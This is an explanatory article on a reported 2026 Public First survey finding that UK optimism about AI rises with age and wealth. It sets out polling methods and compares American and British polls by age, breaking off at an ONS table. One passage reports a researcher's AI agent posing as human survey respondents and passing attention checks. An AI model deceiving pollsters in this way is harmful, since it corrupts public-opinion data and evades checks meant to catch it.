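# The August 2026 Public First survey on age, wealth and optimism about AI

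## The survey and how a poll of this kind is made

In August 2026 the news outlet Politico reported a survey of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) by Public First, a British firm that does opinion research for clients. Optimism about AI rose with both age and wealth. People aged 18 to 24 were the most negative, citing worries about independent thinking and their career prospects.

This result is slightly odd, since young adults are usually the keenest users of AI. CBS News (2026) reported from an American poll that younger people use AI more often and are more likely to feel they understand it. Public First's own earlier British study, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), found that most UK residents under 35 would at least try an AI tutor or personal assistant. Either the people readiest to use the technology now expect the least good from it,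 or the survey measured their views poorly. The second possibility is worth examining because the figure for 18-to-24-year-olds is among the least reliable that an ordinary national poll produces.

Walkden's *New Polling for POLITICO* (2026), a notice on Public First's website dated 20 August, probably refers to this survey. It describes an anonymous online survey of 2,007 UK adults, conducted between 13 and 17 August, which Politico then featured. The notice doesn't state the poll's subject, so the match is based on the outlet and the month. Politico's article and the tables behind it were not accessible, so the country, the wording, the percentages and the size of the youngest group are unconfirmed.

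The country matters because Public First also polls Americans (its 2024 research drew on four polls across the US and the UK), and a pattern by age in one country may not hold in the other. The percentages matter because "most negative" could describe a group in which most people expect harm from AI, or a fairly hopeful group that is slightly less hopeful than older people. The size of the group matters because chance can affect a smaller group's figure more.

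The wording of the questions may matter most. In the 2024 British poll, Dupont and colleagues found 53% of adults optimistic about the effect of technology on the economy and society and only 16% pessimistic, but 66% thought AI was likely to increase unemployment. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), a press release from the think tank whose Center for Data Innovation was Public First's partner on the survey, rightly put both results in its headline, since either alone would have been misleading. Age patterns also depend on the question. Public First asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was that an AI or robot could do their job as well as they could within twenty years. The average was 5.22 among 18-to-24-year-olds and 2.99 among people aged 65 and over. A high score will reflect dread in some people and simply a high opinion of the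 machines in others. The comparison is also complicated by the fact that many people over 65 have no job. A headline about "optimism" can rest on any of these questions, and they would not all give the same age gradient, the change in answers from the youngest respondents to the oldest.

### Who pays, and what a pollster must publish

Much of Public First's polling is commissioned by clients who want to learn something or publish something. Google paid for a large poll on AI and Google's own services, which Walkden's *New Polling for Google UK* (2026) describes. The King's Trust, a charity, commissioned Walkden's *New Polling for The King's Trust* (2025) on young people and work. Tools for Humanity, which develops technology for proving online that one is human, commissioned the survey in Bezalel's *New polling for Tools for Humanity* (2026), which asked about scams, fraud and people's preferences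 on online verification. Sponsorship doesn't make the answers false, but it affects which questions people get and in what order, and a sponsor with a product has an interest in both. Politico wants a story, which is a milder problem, although it favours the most striking subgroup in the tables. Politico is also a repeat client, and Walkden's *New Polling for POLITICO* (February 2026) records a survey of 2,042 UK adults with the same design.

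Public First belongs to the British Polling Council, an association of polling firms. When a member's poll becomes public, the Council's rules require the member to publish who paid for it, when the interviews took place, how many people answered, the exact wording of the questions, how the firm weighted the replies, and full tables. The tables include the number of people in each subgroup, so readers can check how many 18-to-24-year-olds were surveyed when a claim is made about that age group. The rules do not prescribe a sampling method, so a poll can meet all of them and still be a poor guide to what young people think.

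### Finding two thousand people

Public First's notices follow a set form. The firm surveys adults anonymously online, usually about 2,000 of them, over a few days and weights the results. The notices don't mention any quotas or, more importantly, say where the firm finds its respondents.

Online polls draw on two kinds of panel. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, generally for small payments, and the pollster fills its sample from that pool. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of American citizens, drew its respondents from the company's opt-in panel. For a probability panel, the pollster draws addresses or people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, and only those drawn may join. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) describes a British probability panel, Public Voice, whose members all live at a controlled sample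 of addresses from the Royal Mail's master database. Verian acknowledges that building a panel this way is relatively expensive.

When a sample is drawn at random, the pollster knows roughly how likely each person was to be included and can calculate the sampling error from that. Nobody knows those chances for an opt-in panel, so the pollster has to assume that, once the sample matches the population on age, region and so on, people who like filling in surveys hold much the same views on AI as the majority who don't. Probability panels also have this problem to some extent, because people can decline to take part, but they are much better placed because they invite people at random.

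Public First's samples almost certainly come from opt-in panels. The firm doesn't mention random recruitment, and a firm that had paid for it normally would. The sample sizes of 2,007, 2,004, 2,019 and 2,042 also suggest that it ordered 2,000 completed questionnaires and stopped soon after they arrived. Fast fieldwork doesn't prove that a panel is opt-in, since Verian collected 1,427 interviews from its probability panel between a Friday afternoon and a Monday morning.

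Pollsters who buy samples in this way normally set quotas, which are target numbers for each kind of person, say 105 women aged 18 to 24. Once that many have answered, the survey is closed to others in that group. Quotas keep the makeup of the raw sample roughly in line with the population, so less weighting is needed, but they do not make the 105 women typical of young women.

### Raking

A sample never quite matches the population, however carefully the firm fills its quotas, so the next step is to correct it. Public First does this by raking, also called iterative proportional fitting. Bezalel lists the traits used: interlocking age and gender, region, and social grade. Social grade is a British classification of households, from A to E, by the occupation of the chief earner. "Interlocking" means that each combination of age and gender has its own target. Without this, a sample could have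 the right number of young people and the right number of women but far too few young women.

An invented example shows how raking works. Suppose 1,000 people answer. Of the 80 who are under 25, 60 are in the middle-class grades and 20 in the working-class ones. Of the other 920, 540 are middle-class and 380 working-class. Official statistics imply that a sample of this size should have 110 people under 25 and 550 in the middle-class grades.

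The first step corrects for age. Each young respondent gets a weight of 110/80, or 1.375, and everyone else gets 890/920, or about 0.97. The young now count as 110 people, which is the right number, but the middle-class grades count as 605, which is too many. The second step corrects for grade by scaling the middle-class respondents' weights down and the working-class ones up. This shifts the age balance slightly, so the young now count as only 106. The procedure then repeats both steps, and the shifts get smaller each time. After two full rounds the young count as 109.96, which is close enough to 110 to stop. By then each of the 20 young working-class respondents counts as 1.62 people, and each older middle-class respondent as 0.87.

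Raking is a good method, and most of the industry relies on it. It has two limits that matter for a claim about young people. The first is that weighting twenty people to count as thirty-two doesn't add any respondents. If three of the twenty happen to be unusually gloomy, the weights make their answers count for more.

Raking's other limit is that it corrects only for the traits on the list. Public First's notices for its general polls of adults do not list education, past vote, income or wealth. YouGov weighted its American AI poll by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, party identification and votes in the last two presidential elections. Education could easily matter here. Students and recent graduates have their own reasons to think about AI and careers, and if an online panel has too many of them among its 18-to-24-year-olds, weighting by age, region and social grade will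 leave most of the surplus in place. Public First evidently recognises this, because it weighted by education in its poll for The King's Trust, where all 2,005 respondents were between 16 and 25. Social grade is also a rough stand-in at this age, because a nineteen-year-old who lives at home takes the grade of the household's chief earner, often a parent.

### How far chance can move a figure

The margin of error is the usual measure of the luck of the draw. For a share $p$ of a random sample of $n$ people, at the customary 95 percent level, it is

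$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and it is widest when $p$ is one half. In an imaginary poll of 2,000 people, a figure of 50 percent carries a margin of 2.2 points either way. That is the number which newspapers print, if they print one.

The full sample's margin of error does not apply to subgroups. Suppose 210 of the 2,000 respondents are aged 18 to 24, which is about their share of British adults. For a figure of 50 percent within that group, the formula gives a margin of 6.8 points, so the true share could easily be 44 or 56 percent. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a group about a tenth of the size has a margin about three times as wide.

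Weighting widens the margin of error again, because the estimate depends more heavily on fewer people when some count for more than others. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. It is approximately the average of the squared weights when the weights are scaled to average one. If half the sample has a weight of 0.3 and the other half 1.7, the design effect is about 1.5. The margin grows by the square root of that, so the 6.8 points for the young become 8.3. The 210 young people then give about as much precision as 140 would without weighting.

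Public First's notices give no design effect, but figures from other pollsters suggest that the guess of 1.5 is, if anything, low. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for a probability-based panel of 1,330 American adults. CBS News gives a margin of 2.7 points for 2,064 adults, where the plain formula gives 2.2, which implies a design effect near 1.6. The same calculation gives about 1.8 for Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025), which has a margin of 2.94 points for 2,040 people aged 18 to 29. A value of 1.5 might be too high for the raked example above, where the weights vary so little that the design effect is only 1.03. Each subgroup also has its own design effect, which depends on how much the weights vary within it. If every young respondent had the same weight, weighting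 would not widen the margin of error for the youth figure, however large that weight was.

The Harvard survey's margin of error for young people is under 3 points because it covers only young people. A general poll would need about 20,000 respondents to find as many 18-to-24-year-olds.

Polls on AI often report a net score, the share giving a positive answer minus the share giving a negative one. In its 2024 poll Public First asked whether AI would make things better, make them worse or have no impact, and a question of that form invites the subtraction. A net score is convenient, and a good deal less certain than either of the shares that go into it. Every person who moves from "better" to "worse" shifts it twice, once on each side. With a share $a$ positive and a share $b$ negative, the margin is

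$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose 35 percent of the 210 young people expect AI to make things better and 45 percent expect it to make things worse, for a net score of −10. The margin of error on that score is 12 points before accounting for any design effect and nearly 15 after. The plausible range is therefore about −25 to +5, so the score does not establish that young people lean against AI.

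Comparisons between groups have the same problem, because both groups' figures can be wrong. The margin of error on a gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. The table shows these margins for the imaginary poll, with 450 people aged 65 and over as the older group. For the net scores, 45 percent of the older group are positive and 35 percent negative, the reverse of the young.

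| Figure in the imaginary poll | Margin, plain formula | Margin, design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of all 2,000 adults | ±2.2 | ±2.7 |
| 50% of 210 people aged 18 to 24 | ±6.8 | ±8.3 |
| Gap between the young and the over-65s, each near 50% | ±8.2 | ±10.0 |
| Net score of −10 among the young | ±12.0 | ±14.7 |
| Gap between net scores of −10 and +10 | ±14.6 | ±17.8 |

On these assumptions, a 9-point difference in optimism between the youngest and oldest adults could be noise. A 20-point difference in simple shares is very unlikely to be noise, but a 20-point difference in net scores would be only just large enough to distinguish from it.

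The claim that 18-to-24-year-olds were *the most* negative is harder to establish than a gap between young and old, because it requires them to be more negative than every other age group. If the imaginary poll had 340 people aged 25 to 34, the gap between them and the youngest group would have a margin of error of about 10.5 points after allowing for the design effect, and neighbouring age groups seldom differ by that much. Some group has to come last in any table, and small groups come first or last more often than they should because their figures vary more by chance. The real low point could plausibly be at 27 or 30.

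The evidence for the gradient itself is stronger. Suppose that a poll splits adults into six age bands of similar size and that age makes no difference to their views. The six figures could then fall in any of 720 orders, all equally likely, and only one of them rises at every step from youngest to oldest. A steady rise across all six bands is therefore strong evidence of a gradient, even if no two neighbouring bands differ by a convincing amount. The published tables would show whether Public First's figures change steadily with age or shift sharply at the young end.

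Finding out whether poorer young people are gloomier than richer ones requires a cross-tabulation, a table that splits the answers by age and wealth together. If 210 young people are split into four income groups, each group has about 50 people, and the margin of error rises to 14 points before weighting. A poll of 2,000 can therefore give some information about age and wealth separately, but very little about the two combined.

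The formula for the margin of error assumes random sampling, which an opt-in poll does not have. Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications firm, notes that a traditional margin of error does not strictly apply to its own poll of 1,033 American voters because the sample is not a probability sample. The firm gives a "comparable estimate, adjusted for weighting" of 3.0 points. The plain formula also gives 3.0 for 1,033 people, so the adjustment cannot have been large. Such a margin is best read as a minimum, because the formula does not account for error that comes from who joins opt-in panels.

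### Are the young respondents young?

That last part of the error is worst for young adults. Fewer of them stay on survey panels, so those who do are in demand. Payment also attracts people who click through questionnaires as fast as they can, and some of them lie about who they are to qualify. Many of these false respondents claim to be young.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, traced some surprising findings about young people to bogus respondents in opt-in polls. One such poll had shown a sizeable minority of Americans under 30 agreeing that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its own probability panel, very few young adults agreed. Pew had also asked an opt-in sample whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and an impossibly large share of the supposed under-30s said yes. Bogus respondents tend to agree with whatever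 they are asked, so they most distort estimates of rare or outrageous opinions.

Whether bogus respondents could make the young look falsely gloomy about AI depends on how those respondents answer. Suppose 15 percent of the 18-to-24 group are bogus and click at random among "better", "worse" and "no impact". Their own net score is then zero, which pulls the group's score towards zero. If young people truly stood at +20, like everyone else, the poll would show them at +17, a small but false age gap. If the bogus respondents favour the agreeable answer, they make the young look more hopeful than they are. Neither habit can turn a hopeful group negative on balance. So if the Public First figure for the young was below zero, ordinary careless clicking is a poor explanation and may even have hidden some of the gloom. If the figure was merely lower than the rest, clicking could account for a few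 points of the difference.

Careless answers are more likely to distort the reasons that young people gave. A question about worries usually comes as a list of boxes to tick. People who tick at random, or who tick whatever is at the top, add support to every item, and the proportional increase is largest for the unpopular ones. A worry that leads by a wide margin will still rank first, but the order of the worries further down may be wrong.

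Answers written by AI are a newer problem, and a worse one for a survey on this topic. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in online surveys as a person with an invented age, job and education. It passed nearly all of the attention checks that pollsters use to catch careless or automated respondents, and models have improved considerably since. An agent told to be nineteen gives the answers a nineteen-year-old might plausibly give, which in 2026 means expressing anxiety about AI and jobs. While random clicking blurs a difference between the generations, artificial respondents could exaggerate one, or create it entirely, by repeating the pollster's own stereotypes.

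Nobody outside the panel companies knows how common this is, and there is no sign that it affected Public First's survey. The firm's notices do not describe any screening for bogus or artificial respondents, which is normal for notices so short. Such respondents are much less likely to get into a panel that recruits only at addresses it has selected itself. That kind of panel still has trouble with young people, who are hard to recruit and slow to reply. Verian's sample of 1,427 British adults included only 46 men aged 18 to 24, and the weighting counted them as 77. A figure of 50 percent among those 46 would have a margin of error of more than 14 points, before any design effect.

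## American surveys by age

American polls disagree about how views of AI vary with age, and one of the best does not show optimism rising with age. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults from its probability panel whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of those aged 30 to 49, 47% of those aged 50 to 64, and 59% of those 65 and over.

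Among Americans, concern falls with age until late middle age and then jumps, so the oldest group is the most concerned. In the Public First pattern, it would fall at every step from youngest to oldest. The shares who were more excited than concerned are even less like Public First's result: 11% of the youngest group, 12% of people aged 30 to 49, 8% of those aged 50 to 64, and 4% of those over 65. The net scores, excited minus concerned, are −44, −39, −39 and −55, in the same order. McClain and Park treat the youngest group as about as concerned as the 30-to-49 and over-65 groups, which leaves only people aged 50 to 64 as noticeably less concerned.

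Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021, and the history is more striking than the latest result.

| More concerned than excited, % | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

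In each of the first five surveys, concern rose with each age group, the reverse of the Public First pattern. This order broke down only in 2026. Over the whole period, concern rose by 24 points among the under-30s, 17 among people aged 30 to 49, 6 among those aged 50 to 64 and 16 among the over-65s. Excitement also fell most among the under-30s, from 25% to 11%. Young Americans used to be more hopeful than older ones, but a poll from 2023 or 2024 is a poor guide to how the generations compare now.

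Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows the same movement with a different question. It draws on a yearly survey, run with Bentley University, that asks whether AI does more harm than good. The share of 18-to-29-year-olds who thought so was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults it was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, so the youngest adults went from ten points below the national figure to eight points above it.

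### Age, cohort and period

Age, cohort and period effects can all shape how young and old people answer surveys. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life. For example, someone looking for a first job may dread AI and then stop worrying once established in a career. A cohort effect is shared by people born around the same time and stays with them as they age. A period effect is a change across all groups at once. Pew's surveys show an unusually clear one between 2022 and 2023, when concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group after the public release of ChatGPT.

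If young people's pessimism is an age effect, today's young pessimists will probably become more optimistic as they get older, and a new group of pessimistic twenty-year-olds will replace them. If it is a cohort effect, the country will become more pessimistic as older generations die.

A single survey can't separate the three. Repeating the survey helps less than one might hope, because the quantities are tied together:

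$$\text{year of survey} = \text{year of birth} + \text{age}$$

If concern rose by 3 points a year in every age group, the cause could be a period effect of 3 points a year. The same figures would also appear with no period effect if everyone became 3 points more worried with each year of age and each birth year was 3 points more worried than the one before it at the same age. In general, if concern changes by $a$ points for each year of age, $c$ for each later year of birth and $p$ for each calendar year, adding any number $k$ to both $a$ and $c$ and subtracting it from $p$ leaves every prediction unchanged. More years of polling do not solve this problem, so an analyst has to add an outside assumption, such as that one of the three effects is zero.

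In Pew's table, the oldest group was 12 points more concerned than the youngest in 2021, 20 points more in 2024 and 4 points more in 2026. This changing gap rules out the explanation that the young always differ from the old by a fixed amount and that events move everyone equally.

Most of the rise must have come from people in their late teens and twenties who changed their minds, rather than from a more worried generation entering the 18-to-29 group. That group covers twelve birth years. Between 2024 and 2026, two of them moved up into the next group and two new ones came in, so about a sixth of the group changed. For that turnover alone to raise concern by 16 points, the newcomers would have to be 96 points more concerned than the people they replaced, which would require nearly all the newcomers to be concerned and almost none of the people who left.

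So something in those years affected young people more than others. Pew's figures do not show whether this was because they were starting their working lives or because of something particular to their generation, such as having been students when chatbots reached the classroom. If people who were 25 in 2026 are still unusually worried at 35, that will favour the generational explanation.

Among Americans aged 50 to 64, the share more concerned than excited about AI fell in every survey, from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. People age into and out of the group far too slowly to explain that drop. The share more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%, and most of the shift was toward feeling both equally. It isn't obvious why concern fell in this group but not among people a few years older. The fall accounts for nearly as much of the 2026 gap between young and middle-aged Americans as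 the rise in concern among the young does.

### People who are not sure

An earlier Pew survey, from February 2026, seems to contradict the one from June. Pew asked 5,119 adults whether AI's impact over the next twenty years would be positive or negative. The under-30s were the most negative and the over-65s the least (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). The last two columns below leave out people who answered that they were not sure and recalculate the shares among everyone else.

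| Impact on society, % | Negative | Positive | Not sure | Negative, without the unsure | Positive, without the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 48 | 14 | 8 | 52 | 15 |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 39 | 17 | 12 | 44 | 19 |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 38 | 18 | 12 | 43 | 20 |
| Ages 65 and over | 35 | 15 | 21 | 44 | 19 |

The oldest group is 13 points less negative than the youngest, but only one point more positive. More of the oldest group are instead "not sure" (21%, compared with 8% of the youngest). About three in ten of both groups expected equal amounts of good and bad. The table therefore shows that young people are the most pessimistic about AI, but not that older people are the most optimistic. A journalist working from net scores could easily write that optimism rises with age, because the net score climbs from −34 among the youngest to −20 among the oldest.

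The true size of the difference depends on what unsure respondents would say if pressed. Leaving them out means assuming they would divide the same way as others their age. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups then shrinks from 13 points to 8, and the three older groups become almost identical, so the result looks like a step at age 30 rather than a gradient. If every unsure person privately expected the worst, the youngest and oldest groups would tie at 56%.

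Nearly everyone answered the question in the June survey, and 59% of the over-65s were more concerned than excited about AI. This suggests that many of the older people who didn't give a forecast were uneasy about AI rather than indifferent to it. The comparison is loose, though, because one question was about present feelings and the other was about the future.

Older Americans have good reasons to be unsure. Only 20% of over-65s had heard a lot about AI chatbots and 23% had ever used one, compared with 66% of under-30s on both measures. Twenty years is also a long horizon for someone aged 78. When the same survey asked how AI would affect people personally, 29% of over-65s were not sure, 28% expected harm and 17% expected to benefit. Among under-30s, 37% expected harm and 20% expected to benefit. People aged 30 to 49 were the most hopeful, with 26% expecting to benefit, so again views did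 not change steadily with age. Excluding those who were unsure, 39% of over-65s expected harm, close to the 42% of under-30s.

Readers can't tell a real rise in optimism from a rise in uncertainty unless the published account of the Public First survey includes the share of "don't know" answers in each age group.

### Polls that find the young more negative

The American results most similar to Public First's come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. It asked a probability panel about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. In the later survey, 47% of people aged 18 to 29 expected a negative impact and 11% a positive one, compared with 30% and 21% of over-65s.

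The unsure shares were 9% and 12%, so uncertainty explains little of the difference between the two age groups. The older group contains more optimists. The youngest group had 213 people and the oldest had 289, with a design effect of 1.67. The margin of error is therefore about 11 points for the 17-point gap in negative answers and about 8 points for the 10-point gap in positive answers, so both gaps are probably real. The spring survey had similar results, with 53% of the young negative and 9% positive, but it adds less support than a separate poll would because 1,241 people took part in both surveys.

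In the spring, net scores rose with each older age group: −44, −27, −20 and −11. In the summer they were −36, −21, −26 and −9, with the 50-to-64 group scoring lower than the next younger group, quite possibly by chance.

Annenberg also asked about AI's effect on thirteen particular areas, six in the summer and seven in the spring, and the under-30s were more negative than the over-65s about every one. The width of the gap varied a good deal:

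| Expecting a negative impact, % | Ages 18 to 29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 67 | 35 |
| Household utility costs | 53 | 25 |
| Education and skills | 51 | 29 |
| Creative arts | 53 | 32 |
| Employment and jobs | 69 | 50 |
| Medical research | 25 | 9 |
| Privacy and data security | 72 | 64 |

The age gaps are largest on the environment and electricity bills, although older people were also much more likely to be unsure about those (23% against 5% on the environment). The gaps are somewhat smaller on jobs and education, the closest matches to the two worries in the Politico report. On medical research, however, more young Americans expected AI to have a positive impact (43%) than a negative one (25%).

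Differences in AI use make the age gap harder to explain. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users were evenly split on AI's impact on the country, with 29% positive and 29% negative, while people who had not used AI in the past month were 9% positive and 54% negative. Young adults use AI more than people over 65, which ought to make them more hopeful as a group. The gap would probably be even wider between young and old people who use AI equally often.

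Annenberg's young respondents expected AI to damage employment in general, but they were not the most worried about their own jobs. In the spring, 29% of them were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. Among those who were working, the shares were about a third and nearly half. College students with no job to lose may worry instead about never getting one, which the question doesn't cover.

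Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the most consistent age gradient of these surveys. In March, the poll telephoned 1,397 randomly selected adults and asked how advances in AI were likely to affect the number of job opportunities for people. Among Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2008, 81% expected a decrease. The share was 71% among Millennials, 67% in Generation X, 66% among Baby Boomers and 57% in the Silent Generation, all aged 80 or over. The share expecting more opportunities rose steadily with age, from 4% to 13%, and chance would seldom produce either trend.

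The same respondents' answers to other questions followed different age patterns. Between 72% and 82% of every generation were very or somewhat concerned about AI, with no trend by age. Excitement was lowest in the oldest generation, at 20%, compared with 35% in Generation Z and 41% among Millennials. Trust, unlike optimism about jobs, was higher among the young. In Generation Z, 26% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 6% of the Silent Generation.

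### Polls that find the young more hopeful

YouGov's polls for *The Economist* usually find younger Americans more favourable to AI than older ones. In February 2026, younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI and to expect it to help the economy, though in every age group more people expected a mostly negative effect than a mostly positive one (YouGov 2026).

The poll of 9 to 11 May included the closest thing to a direct question about optimism. YouGov found that 33% of adults under 30 were optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, the highest share of any age group. The lowest was 19%, among people aged 45 to 64. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in every age group. Among under-30s, 45% thought AI was likely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over.

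These hopeful young people were also the most worried about work. In the same poll, 60% of them were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs that they and their families depend on. Across the whole sample, 74% of people who were very worried about this were pessimistic about AI, compared with only 35% of those who were not worried. Young people were more worried than other age groups but less pessimistic, so fear of job losses cannot be the only influence on these answers.

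Later in May, YouGov (2026) asked what effect AI would have on people's own lives. Adults under 45 leaned positive, by 45% to 32%, and those aged 45 and over leaned negative, by 38% to 31%. In YouGov's mid-May poll for CBS News, majorities of both young and old expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, but the young were somewhat less likely to. CBS News suggests this may be because they are more familiar with the technology. But in Quinnipiac's poll two months earlier, the generation most familiar with AI was the most pessimistic about jobs.

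Surveys also differ on whether older Americans are more likely than younger ones to think AI is moving too fast. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports on a survey of registered voters in which people over 65 were more likely to think so than people under 30. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates that survey to January. Pew found no real difference between age groups in February, when 61% to 65% of each chose "too quickly". In the Economist/YouGov poll of early May, 64% of under-30s and 79% of over-65s thought AI was moving too fast.

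The most recent comparison by age comes from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. It surveyed 2,140 members of a probability panel in late September, and 64% thought that AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that people under 30 were more concerned about this than people aged 60 and over, but don't give the size of the difference. This fits with the rise in young people's concern that Pew and Gallup recorded, although a single survey can't show a trend. Opinion in the country as a whole changed little between March and September. Quinnipiac University Poll's second *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI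 to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

### Wording and samples

The table sets the youngest and oldest groups side by side. All the polls date from 2026.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, McClain and Park | June | Probability panel | More concerned than excited | 55% (18–29) | 59% (65+) |
| Pew, Gottfried and colleagues | February | Probability panel | Negative for society over 20 years | 48% (18–29) | 35% (65+) |
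| Pew, Gottfried and colleagues | February | Probability panel | Positive for society over 20 years | 14% (18–29) | 15% (65+) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | Probability panel | Negative for the US over 10 years | 47% (18–29) | 30% (65+) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March | Random telephone | Fewer job opportunities | 81% (born 1997–2008) | 57% (born 1928–1945) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March | Random telephone | Very or somewhat excited | 35% (born 1997–2008) | 20% (born 1928–1945) |
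| Economist/YouGov, YouGov | 9–11 May | Opt-in panel | AI moving too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65+) |
| CBS/YouGov, CBS News | 13–15 May | Opt-in panel | Fewer US jobs | Majority, somewhat smaller | Majority, somewhat larger |
| Economist/YouGov, YouGov | 29 May–1 June | Opt-in panel | Positive for own life | 45% (under 45) | 31% (45+) |
| AP-NORC, Ortutay and Sanders | September | Probability panel | AI developing too fast | Higher (under 30) | Lower (60+) |

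Several of the contradictions come from how the questions are worded. Questions about excitement tend to make older people look negative, because people who never use chatbots are unlikely to be excited about them. Older people are also more likely to decline to make a forecast, so the young tend to look negative when a question asks for one. This is probably why the over-65s were Pew's most concerned group in June and its least negative group in February.

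The questions about personal job loss differ in a similar way. Annenberg asked people about their own job and hours, and 29% of under-30s were worried. YouGov asked about jobs that people and their families depend on, which for a student can include a parent's job, and 60% of under-30s were worried.

Wording may also explain why young people stand out so much in Quinnipiac's question about jobs. Quinnipiac asked about job *opportunities*, which matter most to people who are looking for work. Pew asked in June whether there would be fewer jobs in the country in twenty years. Similar shares of under-30s (73%), people aged 30 to 49 (74%) and people aged 50 to 64 (72%) expected fewer, compared with 63% of over-65s. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, 75% of under-30s expected fewer jobs, compared with 84% of people aged 45 to 59. Young people seem to be more pessimistic than middle-aged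 people about the chances of getting a job, but not about the total number of jobs.

The results on personal impact depend partly on the answer options. YouGov found that 37% of all adults expected a positive effect on their own lives. In Pew's February survey only 23% did, but *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows that another 27% chose "equally positive and negative" and 19% were not sure. YouGov's account also splits the sample at 45, grouping twenty-year-olds with people in their thirties and early forties. In Pew's survey the 30-to-49 group was the most hopeful about its own prospects, so a combined group would look more hopeful than the under-30s alone.

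Annenberg and YouGov both asked whether people would support or oppose new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, in their own area. The difference between their results for under-30s is too large for wording to explain. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70% of under-30s were opposed and 8% in favour. In YouGov's poll, which finished about two weeks before Annenberg's began, 50% were opposed and 32% in favour. Annenberg offered "neither" as an answer, but that can't explain the gap, because opposition would still have been 70% if every young person who chose "neither" had chosen support instead. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since Annenberg's figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The results were close for people aged 30 and over, with opposition at 62% in YouGov's poll and between 57% and 60% in each of Annenberg's older groups.

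The YouGov and Annenberg polls agree about older people but differ by 20 points about the young, so the gap most likely comes from the young people in the samples. People in their twenties who join YouGov's opt-in panel may like technology more than others their age. Bogus respondents posing as young could also add to support for data centres and for AI generally. Neither explanation is proven in this case, but both would shift YouGov's results for young people in the direction in which they differ from Annenberg's.

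The division by type of sample is not perfect. The Fox News survey did not use YouGov's panel, but it too found older people more worried about AI's speed. Probability panels also have weaknesses. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of invited panel members responded to the June survey, but the cumulative response rate was only 3%, counting people who refused to join the panel or later dropped out. The young adults who remain could be unusual in ways that weighting does not correct. Still, Pew, Annenberg, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC recruit in different ways, and each found the young more negative than the old on at least one major question in 2026. The polls in which the young were plainly more optimistic about AI's effects all came from one company's opt-in panel.

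Public First's sample was almost certainly opt-in as well. If British panels of this kind also attract young people who like technology, the survey understated how negative 18-to-24-year-olds are, and its finding that they were the least optimistic group is more credible than if the likely error ran the other way. The comparison is only suggestive, because different firms recruited the two samples, probably in different countries.

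## British and European surveys by age

British surveys also give conflicting results for young people, and the main official survey found the opposite of Public First's result. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked 3,510 people aged 16 and over in Great Britain whether AI would benefit them. The share who agreed fell with age, from 47% of people aged 16 to 29 to 16% of those aged 70 and over. The ONS drew its sample at random from people who had answered its earlier surveys, so the usual doubts about opt-in panels don't apply. Even if only 300 respondents were under 30, the margin of error for their figure would be about 7 points after ordinary weighting, much smaller than the 31-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups.

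Young adults are much more likely than older people to expect AI to help them, but the ONS found no difference between age groups when the same respondents weighed AI's risks against its benefits. Overall, 38% saw more risks than benefits, 13% saw more benefits and 43% thought the two were equal.

Other questions in the survey produced several different age patterns:

| ONS, June 2026, % | 16–29 | 30–49 | 50–69 | 70+ |
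|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 47 | 45 | 28 | 16 |
| AI could improve my access to learning or education | 41 | 36 | 21 | 11 |
| AI could put my job at risk | 47 | 49 | 24 | 4 |
| AI could reduce my income | 31 | 35 | 20 | 6 |
| AI could not have a negative impact on my life | 5 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
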